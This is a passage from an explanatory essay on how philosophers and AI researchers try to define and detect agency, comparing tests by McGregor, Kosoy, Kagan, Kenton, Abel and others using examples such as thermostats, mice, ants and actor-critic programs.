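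McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. The system updates as though it has not yet succeeded. This does no harm, because if it has already succeeded, nothing it does next can matter to the goal. They prove in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that an observer can always attribute beliefs that change in this way to a system with no limits on its memory.

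Another result is that every system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial, so such attributions exclude little. A description can make a system's behaviour the only best behaviour if and only if the system is deterministic. A rock of fixed size therefore has such a description, but the mouse that moves towards visible cheese with probability 0.8 does not, even though it has a positive score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If it were best for the mouse to go towards the cheese some of the time and away from it the rest, always going towards it would be just as good. When memory is limited, however, random behaviour can sometimes be the only best behaviour.

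McGregor and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they want to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, not to separate true agents from other systems. They leave open whether a thermostat lacks something important. They also accept that one system can have several equally good interpretations. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A thermostat that turns on the heater in a cold room can be interpreted as wanting warmth and believing that the heater warms the room, or as wanting cold and believing that the heater cools it. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, only the second belief would be true.

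### The program a system runs

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that depends on both a system's behaviour, or policy, and the program it runs. A simpler, earlier version depends only on the policy, and roughly measures how rarely a policy picked at random would serve a goal as well as the system's policy does.

In that version, the agent can use an imaginary second computer, which Kosoy calls the envelope. The agent's policy covers what it calculates there as well as what it does in the world. An observer can attribute a calculation to the agent only if it really happens in the physical world. This could distinguish the toy mouse that read its bets off a card from one that places the same bets but works each of them out. Kosoy suspects that the requirement is still too weak, because a calculation could happen somewhere without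 any causal connection to what the agent observes.

To apply her measure, we have to know which program a physical object runs. Chalmers's reply to Putnam rules out some answers but usually leaves several. We also have to specify how the envelope's calculations correspond to physical events.

### Rules that change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, are less ambitious and look only for something that every agent must have. They sort systems by how they process information:

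- Class I systems respond to inputs in a fixed way and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states or transform their inputs more deeply, but by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems have rules that change because of the system's own earlier activity.

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. A river, for example, is in Class III because it deepens its bed and so changes how it carries the next flood, but it is not an agent.

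The paper puts simple reflexes and thermostats in Class I, including thermostats that adjust their own thresholds. But it also lists "bang-bang" thermostats, which switch fully on or off, under Class II. Its definition of Class I requires that we can work out the input from the output, apart from noise. We can't tell from a heater being on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 18, so Class II seems the better place for an on-off thermostat, though it isn't an agent under either classification.

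A more serious problem is that the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on the timescale at which someone writes down a system's rule. The thermostat that swaps its two settings after three failures seems to belong in Class III, but it belongs in Class II if we describe it by the single long rule *F*. The same is true of the network that learned to play new bandits while its weights were frozen. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency could then no longer be an objective feature of a system, but their own classes depend on the timescale an observer chooses.

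The table compares these tests. The entries for the rock are inferred from each method, as are the thermostat entries for Oesterheld, Kosoy, and MacDermott and colleagues.

| Test | What someone must supply first | Ordinary thermostat | Rock that happens to fit a pipe | Carey's two questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orseau and colleagues | Inputs, outputs, possible goals and possible device rules | Borderline | 50 or 83 per cent likely to be an agent with one pipe, depending on the goals considered. A device with many pipes | Avoids both |
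| Oesterheld | The world's laws, how simple each goal is, and how a rational chooser would pick structures | Probably has a goal about temperature | May have the goal of blocking the pipe | Moves the policy to an imagined chooser. Avoids representation |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A decision variable, a target variable and the effects of other policies | Maximum score, even if the heater cools the room | Maximum score with one pipe, zero across ten | Moves the policy to the choice of variables. Avoids representation |
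| Biehl and Virgo | A machine's states, inputs and outputs | Passes, with beliefs that may be false | Passes trivially | Takes the policy as given. Moves representation to consistent interpretation |
| McGregor and colleagues | The system's response to every series of inputs | Behaves as if it were an agent | Passes trivially | Takes the policy as given. Attributes beliefs without asking which states carry them |
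| Kosoy | The program and how its calculations correspond to physical events | Probably a low score | Probably none, unless someone can show that it runs a suitable program | Moves both to the question of which program runs |
| Kagan and colleagues | A boundary, inputs, outputs and a timescale | Not an agent | Not an agent | Moves the policy to whether a rule changes. Avoids representation |

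## Whether these questions have objective answers

Carey suspected that his questions have no objectively right or wrong answers, while Kagan and colleagues insist that agency is an objective feature of a system. To judge between these views, we need to separate three easily confused claims.

Whether a bakery is on the left side of the street depends on a frame of reference, because people walking in opposite directions will give opposite answers. The choice of frame need not be arbitrary, since only one answer will help a driver coming from the north. Once the frame is fixed, the question has a definite answer. But whether the bakery is near the station may have no definite answer even after we measure the distance, because "near" has no exact limit.

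We can call these claims dependence, arbitrariness and indeterminacy. An argument for one of them may give no support to the others.

### One thermometer, three models

Kenton and colleagues illustrate dependence with the example of a designer whose blueprint determines which thermometer a workshop builds, and therefore whether the readings are correct. They apply their procedure to three models of this situation.

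| Variables in the model | What the procedure labels a decision | What it labels a utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of reading | Blueprint | Correctness of reading |
| Thermometer, correctness of reading | Thermometer | Correctness of reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the last model, the designer seems to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake. More generally, if a model leaves out a utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities. If a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions.

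Kenton and colleagues say the models don't contradict one another, and an example with numbers helps show why. Suppose the workshop builds what the blueprint shows 98 per cent of the time and otherwise builds the other kind. While people use Celsius, the designer draws a Celsius blueprint and 98 per cent of the thermometers show Celsius. If everyone switches to Fahrenheit and the designer knows it, only 2 per cent will show Celsius. In the model with all three variables, the thermometer's mechanism is the workshop's reliability, which stays at 98 per cent. In the model without the blueprint, the mechanism is the proportion of thermometers that show Celsius, which falls from 98 per cent to 2.

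Both models are right, and the smaller one follows from the larger one. So the example supports dependence but not indeterminacy, because each model gives a definite answer. It doesn't support arbitrariness either, because someone who wants the workshop to make better thermometers needs to know there is a designer to talk to, and the model without the blueprint leaves that out.

### Four commitments

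Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take the four properties that Barandiaran and colleagues use to define an agent, and argue that we can't establish any of them without a prior commitment.

| Property | Commitment it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | Where its boundary lies | A person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
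| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to use | A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, compared with a bird that flaps its wings |
| It has goals or norms | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees |
| It adapts its behaviour to its goals | Which changes in behaviour count | A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way |

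The stick is Niels Bohr's example. Abel and colleagues also discuss a learning program that uses a neural network to process its observations. We could draw the boundary around the whole network, or only around its last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. They cite a result by Nan Jiang that the choice of boundary can change which policy is best.

Such examples show that at least two plausible frames often lead to different verdicts, which is enough to establish frame-dependence. But Abel and colleagues also repeatedly call the commitments arbitrary, which requires the further premise that we never have a good reason to prefer one plausible frame to another. They don't argue for that premise. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one, in which case the choice would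 not be arbitrary.

They may mean only that facts about the system don't determine the choice. That claim is more plausible but much weaker. Nothing about a mountain determines whether we should measure its height from sea level or from its base, but a pilot who has to fly over it has an excellent reason to use sea level.

Some frames are simply bad. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Suppose one variable records whether the mouse is in the right-hand square and another records whether it is eating in that square. The mouse can't eat there while it is somewhere else, so no experiment can set the two variables independently. This advice excludes some frames but usually leaves many.

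What we want to know often narrows the choice further. A heat pump owner who wants to know whether crossed wires will leave the house cold tonight should consider the thermostat by itself over several hours. A historian of thermostats should include the designers. The table shows whether four systems from earlier examples adapt in each of four frames, assuming that any maker learns of the change.

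| System | Ten minutes, by itself | A day, by itself | Several years, with any maker | Its whole existence as one episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock in a pipe | No | No | Yes, if someone chose it | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat that swaps its settings after three failures | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commuter who hears that a bridge has closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

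Many of the answers change from column to column, as Abel and colleagues would expect, but the table as a whole doesn't depend on which column we prefer. The commuter adapts in every frame except one in which nothing could, while the ordinary thermostat adapts in only some of those frames. We can therefore say that she is more adaptable without first choosing a frame.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

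There is a better case for indeterminacy about goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to infer what an agent wants without knowing how rational it is. The observer has to divide the agent's policy into a goal and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour:

policy = planner(goal).

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and always does whatever is most likely to get it. At least three kinds of division fit this behavior.

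| Planner | Goal |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses the best action for its goal | To get cheese |
| Chooses the worst action for its goal | To avoid cheese |
| Goes after the cheese whatever its goal is | Anything at all |

These three make the same predictions in every situation, so watching the mouse for longer, moving the cheese or changing the ice can't help us choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish the true division from others that would have very bad results if someone acted on them. Part of the reason is that some false divisions take hardly any longer to describe. For example, we can turn the mouse that wants cheese into one that hates cheese and plans as badly as possible by adding two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions,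 which we can't derive from observation alone.

The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories in physics that make exactly the same predictions. No data can change the relative probability of such theories, but this doesn't matter in practice, since we could use either. The same problem matters more with goals, because someone who wants to be kind to the mouse should give it cheese if it likes cheese and take the cheese away if it doesn't.

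Looking inside the mouse may not settle this either. Suppose we found a state that rises when the mouse tastes cheese and makes it repeat what it just did. We could call this state pleasure, or distress in a mouse that seeks distress. The second description seems perverse, but it fits the same measurements. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids the problem by assuming that agents choose the best actions for their goals, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

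However, their argument starts from a given policy and is about how to divide it, so it can't show that there is no fact about which policy the mouse has. The mouse also counts as adapting under all three divisions, since it changes direction when the cheese moves. An action's influence doesn't depend on anyone's goals, because going right makes the same difference to the chance of getting cheese whether or not the mouse wants any. Indeterminacy about goals is therefore a problem for Carey's question about the ant's desire to save its queen, but much less of one for his questions about policies and influence.

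An even simpler way to attribute a goal to anything is to say that it gets the same utility whatever happens. Every action is then equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal. This description makes no predictions, so it scores zero on measures based on prediction. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond accept that every variable in a model is an agent in this sense, but they call an agent non-trivial only if its response to its inputs changes when the mechanisms around it change. The rock in the pipe fails this condition.

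The condition doesn't seem strict enough by itself. If a river has a constant utility, it counts as a non-trivial agent, because deepening its bed after heavier rain is as optimal as any other response. We could exclude the river by requiring a goal that the system's responses might have failed to serve. Kenton and colleagues' test for terminal arrows also excludes it, because the bed would still deepen if its depth affected nothing.

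### Patterns that nobody has to notice

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a less subjective account of the intentional stance, which can seem to make agency a matter of what someone finds useful. On this account, a pattern exists in some data if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. He illustrates this by adding different amounts of noise to pictures of black and white blocks.

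Suppose a picture has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them takes 900 bits. If we instead describe the blocks and then list the dots that don't fit, and a proportion *e* of the dots don't fit, the exceptions take about

900 × (−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)) bits.

Specifying the exceptions takes 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits if 10 per cent are, and 730 bits if 25 per cent are. If half are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits and there is no pattern left.

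The same calculation applies to behaviour. Suppose a mouse moves towards visible cheese in 800 of 1,000 trials. Listing its moves takes 1,000 bits, but if we say it wants cheese, listing the exceptions takes only about 722. The saving is much larger than the few bits needed to state the goal, and it doesn't depend on who is watching. Saying the mouse has a constant utility saves nothing.

There is a fact about whether a description in terms of goals captures a pattern, but there may be several such patterns. Dennett imagines two observers of the same data, one of whom uses a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a more complicated pattern with fewer. He considers both patterns real. He also accepts that two different sets of beliefs might predict a person equally well, with no deeper fact about which set she has. His account rules out many descriptions, but it doesn't settle whether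 a mouse wants cheese or hates it and plans badly, because the two descriptions are almost equally short.

### When an actor and a critic count as one agent

Some reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic scores each available action by predicting the reward it will bring. Engineers train the actor to choose actions with high scores and the critic to make its scores match the actual rewards. Neither part has reward as its goal, yet the program as a whole seems to pursue reward.

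Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano used such a program in 2019 to question an earlier method of analysing agents' incentives. If we draw a diagram in which only the critic is an agent, the method implies that the program isn't trying to influence its surroundings, which seems wrong. Kenton and colleagues' procedure instead finds two agents with different goals. They add that a less detailed diagram, with one agent that pursues reward, is also accurate.

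Jørgensen and his co-authors point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for this, and supply one based on causal abstraction. A coarse model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if it faithfully summarises what the detailed model says about interventions. We should get the same result if we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise what happens, or if we translate the intervention into the coarse model's terms and see what happens there:

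P(summary of detailed outcome | do(intervention)) = P(coarse outcome | do(translated intervention)).

Suppose a program chooses between actions A and B. A leads to a good state with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.2; otherwise the program ends up in a bad state. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic gives A a score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and B a score of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the actor chooses A. If we swap the two states' reward probabilities, the scores become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor chooses B.

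A single agent that pursued reward would make the same choices, because the critic's scores equal the expected rewards that such an agent would compare. This holds for any other probabilities, so the one-agent model is an abstraction of the two-agent model.

The abstraction covers only some interventions. The coarse model has no critic, so it can't represent what happens if an engineer forces the critic to give B the higher score. The actor would then choose B even when A brings more reward. The abstraction also assumes that the critic is accurate, so it can fail while the critic is still learning. An engineer can use the coarse model to predict how the trained program will treat its surroundings, but not to repair the critic.

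Abstraction can also show that a proposed frame is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with the same goal, each of which chooses 0 or 1. They get a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If each makes the best choice given what the other is doing, they can get stuck at 0, because either would lose by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both, so a model with one agent doesn't summarise the pair correctly. But if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt, both will choose 1 and the summary is correct. Whether two agents with a common goal count as one therefore also depends on how they reason.

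The fit can be approximate. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens divided among five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When each country adopted its median vote, this method's error was 89 per cent lower than that of a baseline that predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9 per cent higher than the baseline's. Part of that failure must come from the random draw, which would be hard for any model to predict. Still, the same people came much closer to forming five agents under the median rule than under random choice, and that difference doesn't depend on the observer.

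### Adaptation from fixed parts

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result meant to keep us from finding agents everywhere just by choosing how to group things. A group of parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything is not a non-trivial agent in a coarse model if three conditions hold: the coarse model treats the group as one variable, every intervention in the coarse model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and the summary of the group's inputs preserves all their differences.

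How a system seems to respond to its inputs can depend on how we summarise them. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heater below 19 degrees, but we record the temperature only as "below 20" or "20 or above". In a cold month, 90 per cent of the readings below 20 are below 19, so the heater is on for 90 per cent of them. In a mild month, only 20 per cent are below 19, so the heater is on for 20 per cent. The thermostat's response to a temperature below 20 seems to have changed, but its rule is the same and only the mix of temperatures in that category is different.

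The proof also seems to need a condition that the theorem doesn't state: the coarse model must include every outside input to the parts. Without it, the learner that plays two rounds of a bandit by fixed rules appears to be a counterexample. Suppose a coarse model groups the two rounds together and keeps only the second pull and reward. The pull then has no inputs in the coarse model, so the grouping can't lose any differences between inputs. Yet swapping the odds in both rounds changes which arm the learner will probably pull in the second round, so its policy in the coarse model responds to the odds.

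Animals adapt even though their atoms follow fixed laws, so it would be surprising if a system with fixed rules could not adapt. A sceptic who describes a learner by one long, unchanging rule and someone who says the learner has adapted can both be right, because the sceptic is using a detailed frame and the other person a coarse one.

The thermostat and the learner both seem to have new policies because the coarse description leaves something out. For the thermostat, this is the exact temperature, which doesn't depend on what the heater did before, while for the learner it is a trace of what its own earlier choice led to. This difference is a good reason to say that only the learner has adapted.

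### What biology fixes

Realists about agency think that some frames match divisions that exist in nature. Keijzer (2006), in *Differentiating Animality from Agency Towards a Foundation for Cognition*, objects to defining cognition by the intentional stance, because we can take that stance towards anything, including a falling stone. If a system is cognitive because we can successfully take the stance towards it, its physical organisation doesn't matter, but humans and stones seem too different for that to be right.

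His alternative, animality, is the organisation of sensing and movement by which free-moving creatures change the conditions around them. The jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, for example, swims slowly to feed and quickly to escape when something touches it. As an agent it is very simple, because it has little to decide. But to swim at all, it has to coordinate muscles across a bell that is enormous compared with the cells that form it. Keijzer compares this to building an arch from three pieces, which is trivial with bricks but not with stones that weigh tons.

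Animality is a clearer criterion than the intentional stance. It includes free-moving bacteria and excludes thermostats, computers and robots. It is also a real physical difference, which would exist even if nobody had described it. Keijzer thinks that agency, by contrast, is something we ascribe, and he offers animality as the kind of organisation to which we can properly ascribe it. A biologist might have good reasons to restrict agency in this way. But the restriction doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a trained network will change its behaviour when its actions have different effects, because the network could do so without muscles.

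*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a different physical basis for goal-directedness. According to its field theory, physical systems have nested levels, and goal-directedness occurs when something at a higher level influences something at a lower one. For example, we might say that a patch of sugar in water directs the bacterium that swims towards its centre. Whether the patch influences the bacterium is a question about the world. But on this account the direction comes from outside the bacterium, whereas Carey was looking for something inside it.

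The realist case is stronger for particular boundaries and functions than for agency as a whole. Organisms maintain some boundaries themselves. A salamander, for example, regrows a lost leg, which no animal does for a tool it has dropped. This supports Burge's view that an act belongs to the whole animal. But someone studying how a blind person finds the kerb may reasonably include the stick, so the biological evidence establishes that the skin is an important boundary without establishing that it is the right one for every question.

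Evolutionary history also determines the functions of some traits. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. Similarly, mice probably seek food because doing so nourished their ancestors. This makes it more natural to say that a mouse wants cheese than that it hates cheese and plans badly. But we still have to assume that the mouse's goals match the functions of its behaviour, and the facts about its ancestors don't establish that.

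Even the best examples of agents are open to dispute. Kenton and colleagues suggest that humans may be the most typical agents. *Why people are atypical agents* argues that the typical cases are simple systems that pursue goals and respond to feedback, such as insects, and that people are agents only by extension, like countries and corporations. The two sides could agree on everything that people and insects do, because their disagreement is about which examples should guide our use of the word "agent".

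### Carey's questions once we have chosen a frame

If we fix a frame, some of Carey's questions become ordinary questions of fact, which an experiment could answer. Others remain vague.

| Question | Answer in a fixed frame |
| --- | --- |
| Is a spinal reflex a policy? | Definite. With the stretch as input and the contraction as output, it is |
| Does a system adapt by itself? | Usually definite, for a stated kind of change over a stated time |
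| Does any state in the ant represent what fighting would do for its queen? | Definite in clear cases, but nobody has done the experiment |
| Does the ant want to save its queen? | Partly vague, because different goals can fit the same behaviour and the same internal states |
| How accurate must the ant's belief about the battle be? | Vague, because usefulness and accuracy come in degrees |

The answer about the reflex relies on the broad definition of "policy" that also covers pipes and thermostats. Someone who thinks a policy must serve a purpose of the whole animal may say the reflex isn't one. But people using either definition would predict the same contraction for every stretch, so they disagree only about what "policy" means.

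It is also somewhat vague whether a state in the ant counts as a representation. The four-part test gives the ant time to learn, which could mean an hour or a month, and it is unclear whether guiding behaviour in nearly all the relevant circumstances is enough. On any reasonable way of settling these details, a state would fail if it never changed with how much fighting helped the queen, and would pass if it followed every change within minutes and guided the ant in every kind of fight. The zebrafish's glial signal, which may only make the fish stop, is somewhere in between.

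Carey's question about accuracy stays vague even if we know everything relevant about the ant, because any threshold for accuracy is a choice. Two biologists with different thresholds could count different numbers of species as having such beliefs, even if they agreed about what each ant can do.
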